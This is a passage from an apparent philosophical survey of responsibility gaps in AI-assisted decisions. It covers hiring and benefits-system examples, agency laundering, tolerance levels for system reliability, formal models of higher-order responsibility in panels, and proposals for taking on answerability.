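Even a complete explanation might not be enough. Kozlovski considers choices where the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the options are exactly equal, such as the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If such choices are common, a system will often recommend one option when it could reasonably have recommended another. Kozlovski imagines a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A when the reasons for choosing patient B are just as respectable. If the system cites A's age, the doctor learns why A was a reasonable choice, but not why A should get the organ rather than B. On Shoemaker's account, an answerable person must be able to explain why one option should be chosen over the other.

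Kozlovski adds that a doctor who sees that either choice would be reasonable has little reason to contest the recommendation. She may accept it and lose some ownership of the decision. Designers could have the system make no recommendation in such cases, but if they are common, the system would be much less useful. Kozlovski calls for further work, ideally with real examples, to show how common they are. The argument is most convincing for choices such as organ allocation, where several very different considerations compete, and least convincing where a law or policy already ranks those considerations.

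In organisations, the person who approves a decision may never see the explanation for the AI's advice. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) proposes that support for an approval depends on whether the grounds for the advice, and its caveats, are still available when someone commits the organisation. On this theory, which is not yet a tested measure, an approval may have poor support even when the AI is explainable, and good support even when it is opaque. For example, an analyst may understand that a forecast is doubtful for new customers, while the director who signs the contract sees only the forecast.

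If Susan understands the system's values but disagrees with them, endorsing them does not help, and she would need to change them. Zeiser cites McDougall, who wants medical AI to be flexible about values so that treatment can follow what the patient cares about. In the hiring example, Susan could set both weights to 50%, and the system would recommend Ben. This gives her much more ownership of the result. But it only works for values that someone has turned into a setting, and a recruiter can rarely change the choice of training data or the definition of a good employee.

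Customising can also give the choice to the wrong person. Patients have a strong claim to decide how much pain they will accept for a longer life, but a benefits caseworker has no similar claim to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is. If each caseworker chose how much weight to give that harm, two claimants with the same evidence could get different answers. The office as a whole should choose the weight, and the caseworker should be able to explain it.

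The difficulties with descriptive systems show that values cannot be kept out of a system entirely, but keeping some of them out can still be worthwhile. A probability leaves more of the value judgment to the user than a label does, and a label leaves more than a recommendation. Zeiser accepts that people unavoidably outsource some value judgments, for example whenever they rely on a scientific study. He thinks attributability comes in degrees, and that the importance of a gap depends on how much a person's own agency matters for the decision. On this view, Susan would need to understand the main weights in her ranking but could leave many small choices to the developers.

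### Agency laundering

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes how a person or organisation can use a process to obscure its own responsibility. The paper calls this agency laundering, by analogy with criminals who mix illegal money with legal income to hide where it came from. Zeiser's cases, by contrast, can arise without anyone hiding anything.

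In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do so, but does not want to face the anger of its teachers. The chair appoints a committee of colleagues who also want to abolish it, then tells the teachers that the committee decided. The teachers can ask the committee for its reasons, but do not know they should be asking the chair.

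One case that Rubel and colleagues discuss is the school district in Houston, Texas, which evaluated teachers with a model called EVAAS and used the results in decisions about which ones to dismiss. EVAAS is a value-added model, meaning that it uses students' test scores to estimate how much each teacher contributed to their progress. Rubel and colleagues say that nobody could audit the results in practice, because each teacher's score depended on other scores. Checking one would have meant recalculating all of them, which would have been complicated and expensive.

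The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of student progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that even if it is, a student's progress is not the same as the teacher's contribution to it. They cite a 2014 statement by the American Statistical Association that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores such models use. A teacher could therefore lose her job for being ineffective because of a score that did not show she was.

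Agency laundering has five conditions, and Rubel and colleagues argue that the district met all of them.

| Condition | Houston |
|---|---|
| The organisation is morally responsible for some area | The district hires, promotes and dismisses teachers |
| It gives a process some causal role in that area | It uses EVAAS scores in those decisions |
| It credits the process with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability | It calls EVAAS a reliable measure of student progress |
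| This obscures the organisation's own causal role | Talk of reliability draws attention away from the district's choice to dismiss teachers over results they may not control |
| The organisation therefore fails to account properly for what happens | Dismissed teachers receive a faulty explanation |

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. In a variant of the university example, the chair expects any fair committee to abolish the subject, but appoints one out of a commitment to governing the department democratically. The chair then owes people an explanation for delegating, and can give one. By the same reasoning, the Houston district could have avoided the charge of laundering by explaining why these scores should decide whether teachers keep their jobs, and how many good teachers it was willing to lose to remove bad ones. These are value judgments that a reliable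 measurement does not settle.

The Houston district is a less clear case of laundering than the university chair, who knew the result in advance and set out to hide a motive. Rubel and colleagues do not show that the district intended to hide anything, and they leave open whether laundering has to be intentional. They do show that the district's explanation did not address what the teachers needed to know.

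A court can use a score without laundering its agency. In Wisconsin, a trial judge referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing a man named Loomis, but also gave reasons based on the man's conduct and history. The state's supreme court ruled that judges must have such independent reasons and must not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Rubel and colleagues accept this as a proper way to keep responsibility with the judge, but admit that a judge might invent reasons to fit a score he has already seen. A rule requiring reasons cannot fully prevent this.

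In laundering, unlike in a responsibility gap, somebody is responsible but avoids having to say so. Rubel and colleagues take no position on whether genuine gaps exist, but they warn that claiming one can itself be a form of laundering. They imagine that the maker of Matthias's robot pet sells it without fully testing whether it can knock over a toddler, then says that nobody could have foreseen the injury because the machine had learned its behaviour. Accepting premise 3 too quickly would help the company make this excuse.

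### Standards that other people set

Susan judges candidates on behalf of her company, so even without a system she would not apply only her own values. Employees routinely follow standards that someone else set, including some they dislike. If following a ranking leaves the values without an owner, following a company handbook might too.

Suppose Susan's company gives her a scoring sheet that assigns 70% of the marks to experience. She would prefer 50%, but she uses the sheet and hires Ana. The company made the value judgment, but Susan can read it, object to it, and tell Ben that the company prefers experience. Ben can then ask the company why. When the weight is hidden inside a trained system, Susan cannot tell him this, and the company may not know the answer either.

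The difference is whether people can find out what the standard is and who chose it. A handbook could be just as bad if it listed preferred universities and nobody remembered who had written the list or why. A trained system could be better if the company had tested it, found the 70%, and formally adopted it. Zeiser says that machine learning raises special problems because developers make many of their choices by intuition and do not always record them methodically. That makes unowned values more likely with AI, but not unique to it.

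Several other writers doubt that the problem is new. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the gaps to the way we think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. *Find the Gap* accepts that machines bring a difficulty of their own, because they lack the moral and emotional experiences that would make them vulnerable to blame, but it sees a bigger problem in organisations often placing their human members where the people they harm cannot call them to account.

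Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, is less willing to excuse the user. She compares AI with habits and social scripts, such as stereotypes, which also shape decisions without our noticing. People are to blame for bad habits because they can revise them. She thinks that AI takes over parts of a decision in new ways, but that users are still free and can still get the relevant information, so they can be to blame for letting their own judgment erode.

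Her main example shows both the strength and the limits of this view. Someone must decide whether to adopt an animal that might be a wolf, knowing only the probability a system gives that it is a dog. The system has a high reported success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs. It would be harsh to blame the user for failing to allow for the snow, since she does not know about it. But she does know that she is relying on a figure she cannot explain, and she could refuse to adopt the animal for that reason. Susan could likewise refuse to use a ranking until somebody told her the main weights. An employee who would lose her job for refusing has a better excuse than a manager who could have asked the supplier before buying the system.

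If responsibility gaps also arise without AI, the case for leaving value judgments to people is strongest when they would weigh the considerations themselves, as the benefits caseworkers did with doubtful claims. That case is much weaker when they would only apply an inherited rule that nobody can explain.

### Learned preferences

A system might instead learn its weights from the person who uses it. Suppose Susan's company trains one on 2,000 of her hiring decisions, and its recommendations usually match what she would have chosen. It is harder to say whether these recommendations express her values than it was in the original example, because the agreement is no longer accidental. If Susan had cared more about experience, the system would have learned to give it more weight.

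Zeiser discusses Gal's classification of algorithms, which runs from those that carry out a user's stated preferences, through those that let her select from a menu, to those that predict her preferences from data about her. He thinks stated or selected preferences best serve attributability and answerability. A user knows which setting she chose but may not recognise preferences that the system has predicted for her. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* adopts a similar standard for medicine, requiring that preferences be "expressed rather than presumed".

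Susan's past decisions, like the benefits office's old files, may contain mistakes as well as values. If she tended to skim long applications late on Friday afternoons, the system may learn to rank short ones higher. She would reject that pattern if she saw it, so a recommendation that depends on it does not express her values, even though it comes from her behaviour. Her values may also have changed since the company collected the data. If she decided last month that she had been giving too little weight to teamwork, the system would still give it the old weight.

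Close choices raise a further problem. Kozlovski presents two accounts of how people make them. According to Ruth Chang, a person can create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it. If Chang is right, a system might predict which career someone will choose, but the person would still have to make the commitment that gives her most reason to choose it. On the other account, the comparison is vague, and a person settles it by arbitrarily adopting a more precise standard. A system could do that just as well, and it would be less clear what anyone loses by letting it.

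Human delegation suggests a reasonable middle position. If an assistant who knew Susan's priorities drew up a shortlist for her, people would normally treat it as hers, provided she had asked for it, understood roughly how he chose, and stood by the result. The same could be true of choices made by a system trained on her decisions, if she checked what it had learned and corrected the Friday-afternoon habit. If she never checked, many of its choices might still reflect her values, but she could not tell Ben why it had turned him down.

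## The reply that designers, deployers and supervisors are responsible

Susan cannot explain a ranking she never examined, but someone built the system that produced it, someone bought that system, and Susan chose to follow the ranking. Many philosophers think that, given facts like these, there is no responsibility gap.

Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a gap. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) adopt a definition by Johannes Himmelreich that refines the usual one. The machine must be a "merely minimal agent", which can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible. There is a gap when no one else is fully responsible for what such a machine did, although a normal human who had done the same would have been.

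The word "fully" makes gaps harder to rule out, because a government that installs a benefits system may be only partly responsible for each wrongful refusal, which could still leave a gap. Himmelreich himself doubts that autonomous weapons create one. According to *Responsibility gaps and technology*, he argues that a commander who cannot control a particular harm still controls the risk of it, and that this is enough to hold her responsible.

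### Instruments and supervision

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that some machines are agents in a thin sense, such as AlphaGo Zero, which represents the Go board, aims to win, and chooses moves that serve that aim. He denies that this makes responsibility hard to assign, because people already use simple agents, such as horses and guard dogs, as instruments. When a guard dog bites a visitor, people know whom to question. The trainer should have prepared the dog for the job and warned the buyer about the risks, and the owner should have kept it away from visitors. Köhler thinks similar but stricter duties apply to people who design and use AI, since designers have much more control over a program than a trainer has over a dog.

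Matthias would object that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. Köhler answers that this matters only if the machine could do harm. Nobody minds that a chess program's moves are unpredictable, but sending out an armed robot without any idea of how it will behave is reckless, and whoever does so is responsible for the result. Most designers aim for a more reliable system and know roughly how often it fails. People who use such a system knowing the risk will often be responsible for any harm it does. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler calls the harm an accident, for which nobody should be held responsible.

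It is reasonable to call a rare malfunction an accident, but the word does not fit a hidden value judgment. A system that pays a claim only when the probability that it is valid exceeds 0.25 will refuse every claim at 0.2, even when it is working correctly. The refusals follow from a view about how bad it is to refuse a valid claim compared with paying an invalid one, and it is fair to ask whose view that is.

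Sven Nyholm, whose account Köhler discusses, bases responsibility on supervision. In one of his cases, a passenger watches over an automated car and would take over if necessary. In another, the makers monitor the car and keep updating it to suit their own preferences. Nyholm thinks the humans are responsible in both cases, although the machine does most of the driving. He compares them to an adult who plans a bank robbery and supervises a child who carries the gun. In his view, the two rob the bank together, and the adult is responsible because the child cannot be.

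Köhler agrees about who is responsible but denies that people and cars act together. The least demanding account he considers is Michael Bratman's, on which two agents do something together only if each intends that *they* do it. A car can do its job by intending to reach an address, while the passenger intends to use the car to get home. A chain of command does not change this, because a superior and a subordinate who act together would also need the shared intention. Köhler concludes that the adult in the robbery is using the child as an instrument.

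Both accounts face the difficulty that a machine, unlike a human subordinate, cannot take the blame. If a soldier disobeys a lawful order and kills a prisoner, the officer may escape blame because the soldier is responsible. Sparrow concluded that when the subordinate is a machine, nobody is responsible. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) conclude instead that whoever relies on something unable to bear responsibility must bear it herself.

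Simpson and Müller argue for this using Sparrow's example of child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings as well as the recruitment. They argue that it is negligent to give dangerous tools to someone who isn't competent to use them, and that negligent people are responsible for the outcome. The same applies to someone who lets a learner driver take the car out alone.

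Simpson and Müller accept that a killing by a child can leave nobody fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, no adult was responsible, because no adult had armed the boys or given them a task. By contrast, people do give tasks to weapons and benefits systems. But the argument relies on negligence, so it does not settle whether an office is responsible if it had good evidence that its system was reliable.

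### The drunk driver

Tracing is meant to cover cases where the person had already lost control when the harm occurred. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits someone, but people hold him responsible because he chose to drink. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, uses the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist.

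A driver who knows he might have a seizure but decides to drive anyway is knowingly taking a risk, even if he does not know that a seizure is coming. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) concludes that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible if the harm occurs, even if they no longer had control by then. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible when it kills civilians, because she knew, or should have known, that this could happen, even though she could not know when or where.

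The driver with epilepsy is a closer comparison than the drunk driver for an office that installs a decision system. Driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home safely, but installing a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces may be the right thing to do, and then tracing leads back to a good decision. The driver with epilepsy is much harder to blame if his doctors had cleared him to drive and he had gone ten years without a seizure. Tracing identifies the choice to examine, and whether that choice was wrong depends on how much risk was acceptable.

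The handbook chapter also allows that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. How often such gaps occur depends on how specific the foresight must be. The manager in the benefits office foresaw some wrongful refusals, but not that they would affect people who had recently moved house.

### How reliable a system has to be

Simpson and Müller offer the most developed account of acceptable risk. They start with a bridge that an engineer must build to a required standard, an official must inspect, and drivers must use within posted limits. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck when the limit was 5 tons, the driver is responsible. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, since making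 it strong enough to survive would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. Setting it means weighing the cost of building the system, its value, the expected cost of its failures, and who would bear those costs. The regulator, the engineer or the user is to blame when a system fails in conditions it was required to withstand, but nobody is to blame if everyone has met the requirement and harm still happens. So a regulator who permits a certain failure rate is not to blame for failures within that rate, provided the rate was morally acceptable.

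With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets its standard. Suppose that no more than 1 in 1,000 patients should suffer hallucinations from the malaria drug mefloquine. To tell whether the drug meets that standard, someone has to count how many of the patients who take it hallucinate. Simpson and Müller think that even when the drug meets the standard, the company is responsible for the harm because it knowingly sells something that can cause harm. They think it may owe compensation but is not blameworthy. They concede that this leaves a "blameworthiness" gap, and think a similar gap could arise when robots kill civilians.

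Simpson and Müller require robots to endanger enemy civilians less than an all-human force would, and as little as the technology allows. An obvious objection is that robots should have to be perfect, because they expose civilians to a new risk to protect soldiers. Simpson and Müller reply that the comparison should be with the risk from human soldiers. They use three policies, two from the philosopher James Lenman and one of their own, to show why the total number of deaths is not enough to judge by. Each policy applies to 20 million people who would otherwise each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

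| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, for the benefit of others. Policy G also divides risk unequally, but it leaves everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think killer robots could be like G.

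A benefits system could easily be like F. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of 10,000 qualified claimants, or 500 people. A new system wrongly refuses 2% of the 9,000 who have stayed at one address (180 people) and 12% of the 1,000 who have moved (120 people), for a total of 300. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but people who have moved are more than twice as likely as before to lose money they are owed. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the office could not justify this to them by pointing to the lower total.

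Their account makes public authorities responsible for setting the tolerance level, which is a value judgment about which harms to accept and who should suffer them. This is a good answer to premise 3 when people have actually made that judgment, but it gives no answer when an office lets a learning system set the acceptable error rate and nobody looks at the rate it set.

### Blameless harm

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp claim in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps at all. When a machine causes harm, either the harm is blameless or someone is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. They think the real danger is a "control gap", which exists when a machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. They also call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent, and they repeat this charge in *Artificial agents* (2024).

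The charge of incoherence applies if a gap is defined as a case where it would be right to blame someone for a harm although nobody deserves blame. Himmelreich's definition avoids the charge because it doesn't require that blame is due, only that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A blameless harm can meet that condition. Suppose a caseworker refuses a claim out of spite, and a carefully tested system refuses an identical claim because of a flaw nobody could have found. Suppose also that the caseworker is to blame but nobody is to blame for the system's refusal. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the system's refusal a blameless harm, while Himmelreich's definition would make it a gap, so to that extent the dispute is about terminology.

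When no one has done anything wrong, losing a responsible person may not matter for blame. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who criticise the "deflationism" of treating the gap as a false problem, distinguish blame from the ability to explain a decision. Telling someone whose claim was refused that nobody is at fault doesn't explain the refusal.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. A control misalignment occurs when control is not distributed as it should be. Stepping in chewing gum is a simple case of the epistemic problem, since whoever dropped it is responsible but has long gone. The 2025 handbook chapter uses the same example to show what a responsibility gap is not, because on the usual definition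 a gap means there is no responsible person to find.

Veluwenkamp's concepts are useful in practice because each identifies a problem people can fix. An office with an epistemic gap should keep better records, and one with a control misalignment should give someone the power to change the system. A hidden weight of 3 might involve both problems or neither. Even if the supplier's records are complete and the manager can change the weight whenever she likes, nobody may ever have considered whether 3 is right.

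### A committee that votes 3–0

Researchers in logic and computer science define these gaps more exactly, in a way that applies even when no machine is involved. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count a person as responsible for a bad outcome if she could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A procedure has a responsibility gap if it can produce a bad outcome for which nobody meets this condition.

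Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth decide benefits appeals as a panel, by majority vote, and wrongly refuse a claimant 3–0. Each can truthfully say that her or his vote made no difference, because the claimant would still have lost 2–1 if any one of them had voted to pay. If they voted simultaneously by secret ballot, nobody is responsible under the strict definition even after a 2–1 refusal, because no member could have guaranteed payment without knowing how the others would vote.

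Voting in turn, with each member seeing the earlier votes, removes some of the gaps. Ines votes first, then Omar, then Ruth.

| Ines | Omar | Ruth | Who could have guaranteed payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | No one |
| Refuse | Refuse | Pay | No one |
| Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Ruth |
| Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Omar and Ruth |

In the first two rows, Ines could not have guaranteed payment because the others might have outvoted her. Neither could Omar, because Ruth would have had the deciding vote. By Ruth's turn, the claimant had already lost.

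Jiang and Naumov then ask who could have prevented the gap itself. If Omar had voted to pay after Ines refused, Ruth would have decided the case, and she would have been responsible for a refusal. If Ines had voted to pay, a refusal would have needed the votes of both Omar and Ruth, and both would have been responsible for it. So Ines and Omar are responsible for the fact that no one is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. If nobody has that either, someone may have third-order responsibility, and so on. They prove that when each of *n* people acts once, in turn, someone always has responsibility of order *n* or lower.

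The person with higher-order responsibility is normally a participant, but the idea extends to whoever sets up the procedure. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a conference chair never assigns a reviewer to a paper, so nobody reviews it, and the chair has second-order responsibility. If the benefits manager could have sent the appeal to a single official, she could have guaranteed that there was no gap, because a single official who wrongly refused would have been responsible. By choosing the panel, she became responsible for the gap, but not for the refusal, since the official might also have refused.

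The definition is narrow because it considers only what people could have prevented. Ruth's vote changed nothing, but she agreed with the refusal, and the claimant can properly ask her why. A 3–0 vote may therefore have a gap in the formal sense and still allow anyone to get an explanation. It is better to have three members who can each defend their votes than a system that nobody can defend.

Martin van Hees and Matthew Braham proved a result about the price of closing such gaps, which Jiang and Naumov describe.

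Suppose a three-member panel must decide whether a candidate has the experience, teamwork and technical skill for a job. Each member thinks the candidate fails on exactly one criterion, a different one for each member, so two of the three are satisfied on every criterion. If the panel decides each criterion by majority vote, it will hire someone every member thought unsuitable.

In this setting almost nobody can guarantee an outcome, so Braham and van Hees hold a member responsible for an outcome if she did not take the most effective action to prevent it. They call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different aspects of the result, for example when one is responsible for the finding on experience and another for the finding on teamwork. They proved that a procedure with no gaps and no fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the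 decision.

The result does not extend to every procedure. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, say that many non-trivial procedures in which people act in turn have no gap and never make more than one person responsible. In their example, a dance team must send a man and a woman in matching colours. If the two men choose their costumes first and the only woman, Ann, chooses last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. They also show that checking a procedure for gaps is computationally hard in general.

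If taken as advice, the dictatorship result supports giving a decision to one official instead of a panel. It does not favour humans over machines as such, since human panels have responsibility gaps too. Few people would abolish appeal panels or parliaments to make one person responsible for everything. Anyone who accepts those institutions already thinks that some gaps are worth having for better or fairer decisions, which makes premise 5 harder to defend.

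### Answering for a procedure and for its decisions

Munch and colleagues describe a government that must choose between human officials and an AI system to decide claims for financial aid. They accept that a government that installs the system is at least partly responsible for what it does. But human officials would have been responsible for their individual decisions, while on the usual view nobody is fully responsible for the system's. They add that if choosing a procedure always made someone fully responsible for its results, it would be puzzling that so many people believe in responsibility gaps. This is weak evidence, since many people could be wrong, and Munch and colleagues leave the question open.

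For value judgments, there is often little difference between being responsible for a procedure and being responsible for its decisions. Suppose a legislature decides that a wrongful refusal is 5 times as bad as a wrongful payment, so the system pays whenever the probability that a claimant qualifies exceeds 1/6. If a claimant with a probability of 0.15 is refused and asks why she got so little benefit of the doubt, the legislature can answer her fully, because it made that judgment for everyone. A caseworker applying the same rule could not give her a better answer.

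The difference becomes large when a case is unusual. If a refusal would cost this claimant her home, it might be 20 times as bad as a wrongful payment, and the office should pay if the probability that she is eligible is above 1/21 (about 0.05). A caseworker with discretion would have to explain why she treated the claimant as an ordinary case. The legislature can explain only why it made no exception for people in her position, and the reason may be that it never thought of them. Answering for a procedure therefore covers the judgments made in designing it, but not the judgment that the general rule suits this person.

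### Weights that the system learned

A designer's responsibility for the weights depends on the objective she gave the system. If she told it to make as few mistakes as possible, she counted every mistake equally, which gives a threshold of 1/2. She may not have noticed that this was a value judgment, but she can fairly be asked to defend it. If she told it to copy ten years of old decisions, her objective set no particular weight, and the figure of 3 came from the records of those decisions.

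Sparrow objected that programmers cannot predict or control what a learning system decides. Köhler would answer that designers control the training and have a duty to check the result. Köhler is more convincing here, at least for a system that stays the same after release. Testing the system on a few hundred invented files would reveal the 3. A supplier who skipped this test is at fault for not knowing, like the man in the treadmill example who threw away the instructions. If the supplier ran the test and kept the 3, they have adopted it and have to defend it.

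The check becomes much harder if the system treats groups differently. Ten yes-or-no facts about a claimant define 1,024 groups, and testing each with 200 invented files would take 204,800 files. A computer could process them quickly, but a person would still have to consider 1,024 thresholds and decide whether the differences between them were justified. Reasonable care probably requires checking groups that someone had cause to worry about, such as disabled claimants, but requiring a check on every combination would be too much. If the system turns out to be harsh towards renters with two part-time jobs and a recent change of address, the designer can explain how she chose what to test, but not why a wrongful refusal should matter less for those people, because nobody ever thought it should.

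This leaves a smaller gap than the one Matthias described. It covers only the value judgments that nobody made and nobody could reasonably have been expected to find, not every unforeseen error. Even when the designer was careless, her fault is failing to look, and admitting it does not provide a reason for the weight.

### Many contributors

People can also be responsible for a harm that many others contributed to, even though responsibility may seem to diminish as more people become involved. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this as a case in which several people were responsible, though it was hard to say how much each was.

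Jiang and Naumov's examples about polluted rivers show that it matters whether each party could have prevented the harm alone. Suppose it takes 15 kg of a pollutant to kill the fish, and two factories each dump 10 kg. Either could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible, and there is no reason to halve either's responsibility. The danger is that each will blame the other. If they each dump 20 kg at the same moment, neither could have saved the fish alone, so by the formal definition neither is responsible. It is hard to believe that a factory escapes responsibility because its neighbour was equally reckless. Jiang and Naumov mention an alternative definition, under which people are responsible if their action guaranteed the outcome. That would make both factories responsible.

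Another approach treats responsibility as an amount. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories allow us to assign and the amount we strongly intuit that someone should bear. In an example from the handbook chapter, a soldier orders a drone to fire after it has identified a suspect, but a manufacturing defect has led it to the wrong man. Most people would hold the soldier less responsible than if he had shot the man with a pistol. If the manufacturer was careless, its responsibility may make up the difference. If careful testing could have missed the defect, the total may fall short of what we intuit, and on this definition there is a gap even though the soldier is still partly responsible.

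Responsibility does thin out among the caseworkers who produced the old benefits files. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system averages the weights implied by 20 caseworkers' decisions. A caseworker who had counted a wrongful refusal as 5 times as bad as a wrongful payment, instead of equally bad, would have raised the average by only 0.2. None of the caseworkers chose the final figure or could have changed it much. The manager's responsibility does not thin out, because she could have had the weight changed.

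## Responsibility without fault, accepted by choice or imposed by law

The manager of the benefits office should answer for the weight the system gave to wrongful refusals because she could have asked what it was. It is harder to say why anyone should answer when everyone took reasonable care and a claimant still lost money she was owed. Some philosophers accept that nobody is responsible at first in such a case, but argue that somebody can become responsible, by choice or by law. Kiener (2024) argues instead, in *AI and Responsibility*, that many people were responsible all along.

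A refused claimant might want to recover the money she lost, to have someone explain what happened, and to know that, before the office refused her, someone had thought about how bad it would be to refuse a person in her position. She could get one of these without the others. An insurer can pay without explaining anything, and an engineer can explain how a system works without ever having considered how much a wrongful refusal matters.

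### A commander who signs in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a military conflict. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if her only connection to a particular killing is that she agreed to this beforehand. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The officer gains the prestige of the post and in exchange gives up some freedom, because what she has to answer for will depend on machines she cannot predict.

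She accepts liability to blame and punishment as a condition of taking the post. Champagne and Tonkens compare her to a patient who consents to an operation and so takes on some responsibility for its risks.

In earlier work, Kiener objects that the commander's agreement cannot make blame fitting, because blame requires a fault. If she did nothing wrong, volunteering for blame does not make her deserve it. If she did do something wrong, others can blame her whether or not she signed.

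Criminal law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, but this gives the proposal little support. Kiener points out that such offences are mostly minor, carry little stigma, and tend to burden whoever profits from the risky activity. None of this is true of an officer convicted because a machine killed soldiers who were surrendering. Her choice to take the post does little to justify the conviction, because she could not foresee which killings she would be convicted of. The army could let her decide case by case whether to accept responsibility, which would be fairer to her, but she could then refuse and leave the gap open.

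If a benefits manager signed a similar agreement, refused claimants would have someone to reprimand and perhaps to sue, but she would know no more than before about why the system refused them.

### Taking answerability

Kiener's alternative is for people to take on answerability instead of blame. On his view, someone who helped to develop or use a system can make herself answerable for harm it causes just by saying so, much as people bind themselves by promising. She can do this before or after the harm happens. She then owes the injured person an explanation, and often an apology and some effort to prevent a repeat.

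Kiener's argument relies mostly on a comparison with promising. According to the philosopher David Owens, promises are valuable partly because they give one person control over what another is obliged to do. If a friend promises to drive you to hospital, you can hold her to it or let her off. Kiener thinks people who have suffered harm have a similar interest in somebody owing them an explanation, which they can insist on or waive. If they merely happen to receive an explanation, they have no such control, and others are treating their injury more like storm damage than like something one person has done to another.

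Kiener does not allow just anybody to take responsibility. A stranger who claimed it could explain nothing, and might seem to be drawing attention away from those who should answer for what happened. This restriction rules out a figurehead with no connection to the system, whom Champagne and Tonkens would allow.

The obvious weakness is that people can decline, and Kiener admits the gap may narrow without closing. He thinks people are sometimes morally obliged to come forward, for example when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully answer for it. An employer could also make answerability a condition of certain jobs. That is easier to defend than the commander's agreement, because it is fair to ask a careful person to explain herself but not to punish her.

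A more basic objection, which Kiener regards as the strongest, is that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. His 2024 argument gives him a reply. If the person was already answerable, her announcement only makes it easier for others to question her.

### The lorry driver

The argument starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. On Shoemaker's account, the driver is not answerable for the death because it does not reflect his judgment. He does not endorse any reason for hitting the child, and he has no reason to drive differently in future.

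Kiener thinks the lorry driver is answerable, because a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, however careful she was. Every driver has a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians, so this driver owes the parents an answer. That answer may be only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. Under strict liability, proof of care makes no difference, but here the driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care, though he still has to answer.

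In support, Kiener uses an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If parents had good reason to take their children to the beach today but could not, they should take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. The lorry driver had reason to keep the child safe and failed, and it would be callous to call the death bad luck and drive on. The next best thing he can do is acknowledge his part in it, tell the parents what happened, and assure them that he took care.

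Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do, not as a conclusive argument. A critic could say instead that the driver should speak to the parents out of compassion, but that would not explain why they seem entitled to insist on it. If the driver refused to meet them, they would have a complaint against him that they would not have against a bystander who also refused.

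With AI, the same condition makes many people answerable. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road. The software occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. On a foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because each was a partial cause of the whole crash, not the cause of one part of it. Similarly, if two assassins' bullets are fatal only in combination, each assassin is answerable for the whole death.

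The size of a person's contribution can affect how strong her obligation to answer is and whom the family should approach first, but not whether she is answerable. She must still have contributed something. If Carol had written a faulty backup system that never switched on, she would not be answerable for the crash, even if the fault would have caused a crash a moment later.

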